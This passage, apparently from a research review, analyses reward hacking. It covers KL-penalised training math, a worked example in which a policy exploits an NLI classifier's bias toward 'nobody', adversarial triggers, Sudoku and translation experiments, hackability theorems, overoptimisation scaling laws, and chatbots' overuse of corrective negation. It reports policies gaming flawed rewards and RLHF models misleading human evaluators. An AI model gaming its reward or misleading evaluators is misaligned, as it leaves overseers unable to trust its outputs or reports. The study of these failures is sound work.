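π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β]

If every output with a negation scores Δ more than every output without one, training multiplies the odds of a negation by exp(Δ/β). The one-logit policy shows how training arrives there. With the penalty included, its equation becomes

dz/dt = η p(1 − p)[Δ − β(z − z_ref)]

where z_ref is the logit of the reference policy. Movement stops when z has risen by Δ/β.

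The exponential can turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as often.

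They also show that outputs with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy, whatever β is. Suppose that clever contradictions without a negation also score 0.95, but the reference policy writes them 1% of the time and writes negations 5% of the time. Training multiplies both frequencies by the same factor, so negations remain five times as common. Wang and colleagues remark that optimisation favours surface features because they are easier to produce than real quality. Under a KL penalty, "easier" means that the reference policy already writes them more often.

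### The guitar example with numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The reference policy uses a negation word in 5% of its attempts to contradict the guitar sentence. Attempts with a negation word get a proxy reward of 0.95, and 30% of them are real contradictions. The other attempts get 0.60, and 55% of them are real contradictions. The average proxy reward is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62, and the true success rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 55% = 54%.

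The reward gap is 0.35. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a negation by exp(3.5), about 33. The odds rise from 0.053 to 1.74, which is a probability of 64%. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| Policy | Outputs with a negation | Proxy reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 0.62 | 54% |
| β = 0.2 | 23% | 0.68 | 49% |
| β = 0.1 | 64% | 0.82 | 39% |
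| β = 0.05 | 98% | 0.94 | 30% |

Half of the outputs contain negation when β = 0.35 / log 19, or about 0.12. Near this value, a modest change in β changes the policy a lot, which is one reason developers treat the choice of β as a safeguard.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the policy's negated sentences are less often correct than its others. In SNLI, the opposite was true of the sentences people wrote, but a policy can add "nobody" to any sentence, whether or not that makes it a contradiction. If 70% of the policy's negated sentences were real contradictions, training with β = 0.1 would raise true success from 56% to 65%. The proxy reward would still rise from 0.62 to 0.82, exactly as before, so the developer could not tell the two cases apart by watching the reward.

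The second assumption is that every sentence without a negation scores 0.60. Suppose instead that half of them score 0.90 and half 0.30. The average is the same, but with β = 0.1 negation rises only to about 15%, because the policy can get nearly as much reward by writing more of the sentences that score 0.90. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, negation still reaches 94%. When scores vary like this, the average gap is a poor guide to the outcome, which depends more on how the cue compares with the best alternatives that the policy already writes fairly often.

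### Using log-odds as the reward

A developer could use the classifier's log-odds as the reward instead of its probability. In the original example, the score of 0.95 becomes 2.94 and 0.60 becomes 0.41, so the gap grows from 0.35 to 2.54. At the same β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a negation by about 10¹¹, and the policy leaves out the negation roughly once in 5.6 billion outputs. Bringing the share of outputs with a negation back to 64% would take a β of about 0.73.

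A larger β can correct for the scale, but using log-odds as the reward also changes how much each sentence gains from the cue. The SNLI counts imply that a negation raises the log-odds by 1.03. If the reward is the probability, a sentence that scored 0.60 gains 0.21, but one that scored 0.95 gains only 0.03, so the policy gains little reward by adding a "not" to a sentence that is already a clear contradiction. If the reward is the log-odds, both sentences gain the full 1.03, so the policy has the same incentive to add the word everywhere.

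Preference-trained reward models usually produce Bradley-Terry scores, which have no upper limit and whose differences are log-odds. If such a model has learned a fixed bonus for a phrase, even an excellent answer scores higher with the phrase in it.

### Choosing the best of n outputs

Best-of-n sampling can amplify a shortcut without any training of the policy. The reference policy writes n outputs, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In the guitar example, every negated sentence outscores every sentence without negation, so the system returns a negated sentence whenever at least one of the n outputs is negated, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

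The policy still writes a negation in only one of 20 attempts, but the chance that at least one of n samples contains a negation is 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. True success falls to 41% and 31%, respectively.

Only the ranking of the scores matters here, so switching from probabilities to log-odds changes nothing, and neither would shrinking the gap from 0.35 to 0.001. Variation in the scores matters because it can change the ranking. If some sentences without a negation scored 0.97, the system would return one of those whenever it had one to choose from.

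### A cue can also spread under a correct reward

A biased reward model is one of several possible causes when "not" becomes more frequent during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) adapts an equation that the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 for an output with some trait and 0 for one without it, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the output's probability. The change in the trait's frequency is then the covariance of ω and s.

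In the guitar example with β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of each negated output by 12.7 and that of each other output by 0.38. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × (12.7 − 0.38), or 0.585, which equals the rise in the share of negated outputs from 5% to 64%. The equation doesn't show why ω was high. The negation itself could have earned the high score, or it could have appeared in outputs that scored well for a good reason.

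Soubki and colleagues tested the second possibility by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right 25% (chance level with four options) or 10% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

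The reward in this experiment contained no error. The models learned to rely on the hints because following them often led to the right answer. Similarly, a chatbot could come to use more negation under an unbiased reward model if its better answers happened to contain more of it. Finding out whether the reward model favours the word itself takes a separate test, such as a minimal pair. The equation only accounts for changes between two versions of a policy and does not predict how training will continue.

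### Searching a fixed classifier for words that fool it

The calculations assume that a policy will come across high-scoring negations. Earlier work on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, shows how easily a search can find such words. Wallace and colleagues looked for a single word that would fool SNLI classifiers when placed in front of any hypothesis. They began with a neutral word such as "the" and calculated how small changes to its vector, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, would affect the loss for the wrong label. They used this to choose a better word from the whole vocabulary, then repeated the process.

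For entailments, the word that lowered accuracy the most was "nobody". It cut the accuracy of the two classifiers used in the search from about 89% to 0.03% and 0.15%. The accuracy of a third classifier, not used in the search, fell from 91% to 0.50%. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. When the researchers skipped the search and tried words with a strong association, "no" reduced one model's accuracy on entailments to 2.26% and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

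*MINIMAL* (2021) found triggers without using any of the dataset's examples, and a one-word trigger cut accuracy on entailments from 90.3% to 0.06%. Triggers built from the hypothesis alone worked as well as those built from both the premise and the hypothesis. This fits the earlier finding that hypotheses contain strong cues to their labels.

Accuracy figures like these overstate how much negation words differ from other words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailments from 91% to 0.06%, but the randomly chosen word "sisters" reduced it to 0.6%. Which wrong label the model predicts is more informative. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), the most common prediction was contradiction after adding "nobody", but neutral after adding the random word "diners". A policy rewarded for contradiction would therefore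 gain far more from "nobody" than from "diners".

Wallace and colleagues found no word that reliably made contradictions look like entailments. Even with the best one, "joyously", the three classifiers were still between 61% and 73% accurate. They suspect this is because the classifiers treat word overlap with the premise as a cue for entailment, which one fixed word cannot strengthen. A generator can strengthen it, because it sees the premise and can copy from it.

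### Generators trained to fool classifiers

Two projects replaced the word search with a text generator trained by reinforcement learning, so they are closer to ordinary reward training. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) trained a generator to rewrite spam emails so that a fixed spam filter would accept them. The filter was 96.0% accurate on held-out messages from a dataset built around emails from the energy company Enron. The reward combined the filter's probability of "not spam" with a measure of similarity to the original message, so that the generator would preserve the meaning.

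At first the generator made sensible changes, such as replacing or deleting words typical of spam. As training continued, it often produced strings of Enron office vocabulary like "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda", which Wong described as reward hacking. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which ignores word order and adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each word. Enough words from genuine Enron emails could therefore outweigh anything else in the message, and the resulting score more than made up for the penalty for losing the meaning. Every training run eventually collapsed into repetitive text, so the evidence is limited to sample outputs, with no success rate.

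Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, got more stable results. They first trained their generator on paraphrases and misspellings, then rewarded it for lowering a classifier's confidence in the correct label. Rewritten film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%. Without the reinforcement stage, the generator cut it only to about 56%, so reward training accounted for much of the effect. In a sample of 100 rewritten reviews that fooled the classifier, 94.6% of human judgements still matched the original label.

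The last figure depends on the reward, which included two measures of similarity to the original review. Reward training usually has no such terms. The KL penalty doesn't require any particular output to keep its meaning, so the text can get worse, as it did with the spam emails.

These attacks also differ from ordinary training because they start with a text whose correct label is known and reward the generator only for moving the classifier away from that label. In the guitar example, by contrast, a real contradiction and a false one earn the same reward if they get the same score, so the policy can also succeed by writing real contradictions. The attacks show that high-scoring errors exist and that a generator can find them using only scores. Whether ordinary training would favor those errors over correct outputs depends on how often the policy writes each and how well each scores. Researchers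 have tested this in controlled experiments on Sudoku and translation.

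## Can a reward model that is right 99% of the time still be exploited?

A reward model that is right 99% of the time can still be exploited. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs, and *AdvEntuRe* (2018) found a negation word in only 201 of them, 108 of which are contradictions. A classifier that labeled all 201 pairs as contradictions and made no other mistakes would score 99.1%, yet it would accept any sentence with a "not" as a contradiction.

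Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a text-generation task to test whether training leads a policy to exploit such a flaw. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid, read row by row, and must write the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid. Sudoku suits this test because its rules determine whether a grid is actually valid, and because the researchers could plant a known fault in the classifier's training data. They planted a different fault in each of three experiments.

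### Wrong labels

In the experiment on wrong labels, the classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. 500 of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The classifier got 99.3% of the test grids right, but it also accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7, provided they had the full 81 numbers.

A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 invalid ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Reward training raised the average reward above 0.8, but about 85% of the outputs then ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

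The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty doesn't obviously predict this. It keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions, and only one in a thousand of the grids the generator had imitated ended in 7. If valid grids scored about as well as invalid ones ending in 7, they should have stayed far more common. A more likely explanation is that "end with 7" is easier for a network to learn, because this single rule earns the reward on every prompt, whereas the generator has to work out a new valid completion for each one. This generator had only 43,000 parameters, which gave the easy rule a large advantage. Pang and colleagues also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest proxy reward, to show the problem. They present the result as proof that such gaming can happen, and leave open how easily it happens in practice.

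The word "nobody" has the same advantage as the final 7, since a generator can use it with any premise. But a few wrong labels would do less damage to what a classifier learns about "nobody". The 500 bad grids did so much damage because they were the only evidence about grids ending in 7, and they all supported the same conclusion. SNLI has roughly 10,800 pairs with a negation. If annotators mislabelled 0.05% of the corpus, or 285 pairs, and every error labelled a negated sentence a "contradiction", the share of contradictions among negated pairs would rise only from 58.4% to 61.0%. A rare phrase such as "by no means" is more vulnerable, because a handful of careless labels could be a classifier's only evidence about it.

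### A pattern in correctly labelled data

A classifier can fail just as badly when all its training labels are correct. Pang and colleagues trained another classifier on 200,000 valid Sudoku grids and 200,000 randomly generated invalid ones. The last nine numbers of a valid grid never repeat, because they form its bottom row, but nine random digits contain a repeat 99.9% of the time. A rule that checked only the bottom row for repeats, ignoring the other 72 cells, would therefore score about 99.95% on a balanced test, close to the trained classifier's 99.9%.

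In the first 1,500 steps of reward training, the generator's outputs broke down like this:

| Last nine numbers | Whole grid | Outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Invalid | 13,053 | 0.670 |
| No repeat | Invalid | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| No repeat | Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |

Of the outputs with no repeats in the bottom row, 92.8% were invalid. Training did little to correct them because invalid grids with no repeats in that row scored on average 0.313 higher than other invalid grids, and fully correct grids scored only another 0.016 higher.

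This experiment is the closest to the negation cue in SNLI, though the Sudoku cue was more reliable. The bottom row almost determined the label in the Sudoku data, while 41.6% of SNLI pairs with a negation are not contradictions. A classifier trained on SNLI can therefore gain more accuracy by using the rest of the sentence, so its reward should favour the cue less strongly.

### Text unlike anything in the training data

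In the remaining Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data, valid or invalid, ended in 1. The classifier scored 96.5% on test grids of the same kind. It accepted only 1 of 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. When the classifier supplied the reward for training, the average reward again passed 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the completions were valid.

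People writing sentences for an NLI dataset rarely put three or four negations in one, so a classifier's score for "Nobody is not never singing" is a guess about unfamiliar text. If the score is too low, the policy will drop such sentences. If it is too high, training will produce more of them, and the developer's test set won't reveal the error because it also has few such sentences.

### The same faults in translation and summarization

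Pang and colleagues also found these problems in data that nobody had tampered with. For Chinese-to-English translation, they used a dataset in which experts mark the worst errors in each translation, and trained a classifier to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked. After reward training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The generator scored 23.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, without reward training and never above 21.0 with it. The total reward was the sum of the tokens' rewards, so an extra ellipsis could add nearly a full point of reward without improving the translation.

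When Pang and colleagues retrained the classifier and generator, the generator began to overuse other words. In one run it overused "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the tokens in the data and is free of error about 95% of the time. A sentence about countries that had reported evidence of the Zika virus became one about countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence". In another run the generator overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that a generator blocked from using one such token would start using others, which might be less conspicuous. If a developer blocked "nobody", the generator might switch to "no one" or "never".

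Another example comes from a gap in the training data. A generator had to summarise several news articles and stay faithful to all of them. Its reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate and had been trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. More than 90% of the generator's summaries were one or two tokens long. Summaries that short can hardly be unfaithful, so the classifier may have been right about many of them, but they were useless.

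The other generator translated German into English and was rewarded by BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. Its average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but it repeated itself more and more on long passages. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, with more than 40% of their three-token sequences repeated, so the training data contained hardly any evidence that repetition was bad. BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations of long passages an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. Stronger KL penalties did not fix this problem.

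### Why a test score gives no guarantee

A reward model's test error is an average over the test data. Let e(y) be 1 if the model misjudges text y and 0 otherwise, and let D(y) be the probability of drawing y from the test distribution:

test error = Σ D(y) e(y)

Once the model supplies the reward, the relevant average is over the policy's own outputs:

error in use = Σ π(y) e(y)

The reward model is the same in both lines, but training the generator raises π(y) wherever the reward is high, including where it is high by mistake. If the reward model overrates some group of texts, its error rate on the generator's outputs can approach 100%, no matter how rare that group was in the test data.

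The KL penalty discourages this. Suppose the reference policy writes overrated texts with probability ε, and training turns it into a policy that writes only those texts, in the same relative frequencies. The divergence is then log(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 1% and 7.6 for ε = 0.05%, the rate of wrong labels in the Sudoku data. With β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.46 and 0.76 units of reward. A reward model whose overrated texts are 20 times rarer is therefore safer, but the penalty for exploiting it is only 0.30 units larger, or 0.03 with β = 0.01.

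Test accuracy also counts all errors equally, although their effects on training differ. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and learns from exact gradients. In this setting, scoring errors on outputs that the policy almost never writes at the start of training have a negligible effect. Some errors even help, because too low a score for a common but mediocre output can keep the policy from settling on it.

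Their guarantee about rare outputs is narrow, though. Let Δ be the largest scoring error, T the training time and B the length of the longest vector that represents an output. If the initial probability of all misjudged outputs together is at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

then the trained policy's probability for any set of outputs is within ε of what training on the true reward would have produced. (Here ε is the permitted difference.) With Δ, B and T all equal to 1 and ε = 0.05, the misjudged outputs must start below 0.0005%. Grids ending in 7, at about 0.1%, were far too common to qualify, and so is "nobody" in almost any language model's attempts at contradiction.

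Accuracy is still a useful measure. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models worked in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by their likely harm, which predicted reinforcement learning outcomes better, but the correlations were sometimes still weak.

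### Almost any imperfect reward is hackable in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe regardless of how training moves the policy. Let J₁(π) be a policy's average true reward and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. They call the two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

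J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Changing from π′ to π would then increase the proxy reward and reduce the true reward. The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text of limited length fits these assumptions if the state is the text so far.

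For whole outputs to one prompt, the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is a linear function of the output probabilities. If two reward functions rank policies differently by this average, some change in the probabilities raises one average and lowers the other. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it can always make a small change of this kind.

Even a reward model with perfect accuracy can be exploited. A classifier might give a probability of contradiction of 0.9 to "Nobody is on the stage", 0.8 to "The woman is asleep" and 0.1 to "Nobody is singing". With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels all three correctly. Suppose the proxy reward is this probability, and the true reward is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. A policy that always writes "The woman is asleep" has a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 1. A policy that writes "Nobody is on the stage"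 nine times out of ten and "Nobody is singing" the rest of the time has a proxy reward of 0.82 and a true reward of 0.9. The rewards are hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

But a policy that went on to maximise this proxy would always write "Nobody is on the stage", which is a real contradiction. The theorem proves that a harmful step exists but doesn't show whether training will take it or stay there. *Correlated Proxies* argues that this standard for a safe proxy is too restrictive. It calls a proxy hackable when J₁(π*) < J₁(π_ref), where π* is the policy that maximises the proxy (symbols adapted from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025). By that definition, the classifier in the example isn't hackable, because π* writes only real contradictions. Skalse and colleagues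 also call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

They also proved that useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either exactly as the true reward does or the opposite way. The result offers little reassurance about language models, because training can change their probabilities continuously.

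### How much optimization a reward model can take

Measuring when the true reward starts to fall takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

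The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy model and its data. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n and at log d = a/b − 1 for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, further optimization loses true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

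Gao and colleagues found that proxy models with more parameters or more data were more robust to exploitation. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust, however they reached that loss. If so, a test score would be a fair guide to robustness, at least among models trained on the same kind of data with no planted fault.

Their analysis also helps to explain why a shortcut is worse than ordinary noise. Suppose that the proxy is the true reward X plus an independent random error Z, both normally distributed. When a policy selects outputs with higher proxy scores, the fraction of the gain that is real is

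Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error's variance is a quarter of the true reward's, 80% of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. This kind of noise makes optimization less effective, but it can never make the true reward fall. The gold scores did fall, so the errors either had some other distribution or depended on quality. A bonus for "nobody" depends on quality if the policy's sentences with that word are correct less often than its other sentences.

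The newest work on these curves asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

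σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. More data therefore brings diminishing returns, and the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gain rose in line with √(log M) as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by 40%. For the smallest proxy models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

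This result has limited relevance to shortcuts for two reasons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. Their theory also treats the answers' rewards as independent, so a mistake about one answer doesn't affect the others, whereas a reward model's reliance on a negation word affects its scores for every answer containing that word.

### Errors that did little damage

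Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a reward has many errors but they share no common cue. Models learned to write short programs and were rewarded for passing a set of tests. One group trained with the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other trained with about 105 extra tests per task. Both groups used the same 250 tasks and otherwise identical training, with no KL penalty. In one model family, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times under each reward. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

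The inflation was real, since nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs in that family contained genuine bugs, though many of the others failed only because of quirks in the extra tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed level from the first steps through step 400. The models kept making mistakes they already made before training, and in the largest category all 55 wrong programs were different. A bug that slips past the tests for one task gets no reward on the next, so the policy had no general trick to learn, such as a final 7 or an added "nobody" that is rewarded on every prompt. Longer training or larger models might still uncover a trick that works across tasks, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale.

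Zhang also cites earlier work that separates random from systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of the rewards with little loss. Egashira and colleagues found that, on arithmetic problems, systematic false positives made training plateau at poor performance or even collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their rate. A reward model that makes systematic errors 1% of the time can therefore be worse to train on than one that makes random errors 15% of the time.

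### A summarizer that improved under an NLI reward

The best counter-evidence comes from a study that used the same kind of classifier as the guitar example. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers to write sentences that an NLI classifier judged to follow from a news article. Human raters then compared 100 summaries from each of several systems, with three raters per summary.

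| 11-billion-parameter summarizer | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to raters | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important points, according to raters | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 61.0% |

The classifier gave much higher scores than the raters, whom the researchers had told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. But the gap was almost as large before training, since the classifier's score rose by 30.7 points and the raters' by 29.3. If the policy had mainly been exploiting the classifier, the raters' score should have risen much less.

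Several things could explain the difference from Pang and colleagues' near-empty summaries, starting with what the reward measures. The easiest way to make a summary more likely to follow from an article is to say less or be vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's verdict changed during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". In moderation, those changes make a summary more accurate. Adding "nobody" to a sentence to earn a reward for contradiction has no such benefit unless it happens to make the sentence false.

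The shape of the reward may have helped too. It was the logarithm of the classifier's probability of entailment, so it could not exceed zero. Improving a summary that already has a probability of 0.95 can add only 0.05 to the reward, while raising another from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61. The policy therefore had most to gain by fixing its clear failures. The classifier also had 11 billion parameters, and its training data came from Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool earlier models. That should have made it rely less on simple cues, although Roit and colleagues did not test for them.

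A good classifier did not protect a smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters. When Roit and colleagues trained it with the same settings, it collapsed into producing summaries half as long as the human-written ones, which they describe as hacking the reward. They suggest that a larger policy can satisfy the reward without losing its other skills, and that a larger reference policy gives a more reliable penalty for odd outputs. Training also did not fix errors that the classifier could not detect. The raters found 39 of the best system's 100 summaries unsupported, most often because of an added name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of those additions.

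### A case of hacking that reversed

Some reported cases of reward hacking result more from the experimental setup than from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published in 2025, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at persuading human evaluators without making them more correct. One of its tasks was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts in 2026, reran part of that work and found two serious problems. The code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all.

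A reward model that can't see the full story resembles the classifiers that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses without their premises. It can't check whether an answer is true, so it can only score how the argument sounds. With the original setup, the re-analysis reproduced the reported result: reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model whose context was long enough to fit it, and let the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

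The post attributes the original hacking entirely to the missing information, but its control experiment suggests a more complicated cause. When the researchers kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the stories explains why the policy learned to answer correctly, but the new model or one of the smaller changes seems to have been enough to stop the decline. The re-analysis covers one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The researchers accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and dispute only how much the original experiment shows about this problem.

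### The missing experiment on negation

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a classifier with a known negation shortcut. Roit and colleagues used a similar method, but they rewarded entailment, so the usual shortcut would discourage negation. They also did not count negation words.

Two other results come close. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) shows samples from a generator trained, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to satisfy a classifier for very negative sentiment. The samples repeat stock phrases such as "I hate it so much" and "It just sucks". These sentences really are negative, so they show a loss of variety rather than a mistake by the classifier. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.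 An apology doesn't make an answer good, so this is a true word-level shortcut, but it is a single case study.

It therefore remains untested how far a capable language model would exploit the word "nobody" when it could also earn the reward by writing real contradictions.

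## Do the reward models behind chatbots favour negation?

Without a controlled experiment on negation, the best evidence is a habit chatbots have. They often reject one description to assert another, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", an example from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026). This construction, also used in the dolphin sentence, is called corrective negation, and people used it long before chatbots did. Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, finds several cases in *Julius Caesar*, including "The fault, dear Brutus, is not in our stars, but in ourselves".

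The construction has become more common since ChatGPT appeared. In a sample of 490,000 English web pages, the Pew Research Center counted 0.87 uses per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 and 2.36 at the start of 2026. *AI Tells* (Druck et al., 2026) compared web articles from before ChatGPT with articles that language models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing", a broad category that includes "rather than", "not just" and "does not", about 12 times as often as the human writers. It used em dashes 88% less often, so OpenAI seems able to remove some habits. An OpenAI product manager told Oremus that ChatGPT uses the construction too often and that the company is working on it.

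Chatbots don't overuse the construction in every genre, though. Boggia compared three Claude models with human writers in seven genres. The models used it about 2.2 times as often as people in speeches, but only 0.2 times as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. If the second difference is real, it counts against the simplest explanation, a fixed bonus for the construction, which should raise its frequency in every kind of text.

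Reward training could explain the habit if raters tend to pick answers with the construction, reward models learn from those choices to score such answers higher, and generators use the construction more after training. In October 2026, two research groups published evidence on all three points, one for English and one for Mandarin.

### A sevenfold rise in "rather than"

The English evidence mostly concerns a single phrase. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers on natural language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The phrase contains no negation word, but it rejects one thing in favour of another, as "not X, but Y" does, with the rejected half at the end. After correction for false matches, the related form "X, not Y" rose about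 tenfold, while "instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer. A general taste for contrast would have raised all of these, so the growth seems specific to certain wordings.

To test whether language models do this, the researchers gave them the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. For the 2019 titles, the original human-written papers use the phrase 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used it 0.08 times, GPT-5.6-sol 1.62 times and GPT-6-sol 1.98 times. On a smaller set of the same titles, three recent Claude models used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times. Models from at least two developers therefore overuse the phrase, and any explanation must also cover why GPT-4o hardly used it.

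### Which answers raters choose

Zamaraeva and colleagues then examined four public preference datasets. For each construction, they recorded which answers contained it and estimated how much it changed the odds that the rater chose the answer. They held length fixed, because raters tend to choose longer answers.

| Dataset | Rated by | "rather than" | "not X but Y" | "X, not Y" | "not only X but Y" |
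|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | people | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.39 |

A value of 1 means the construction made no difference. At 1.37, if two answers are equally long and only one contains "rather than", the rater picks that one 58% of the time, and at 1.24, 55% of the time. People favoured the phrase more consistently than the language models did, and the two GPT judges tended to choose answers without plain "not X but Y".

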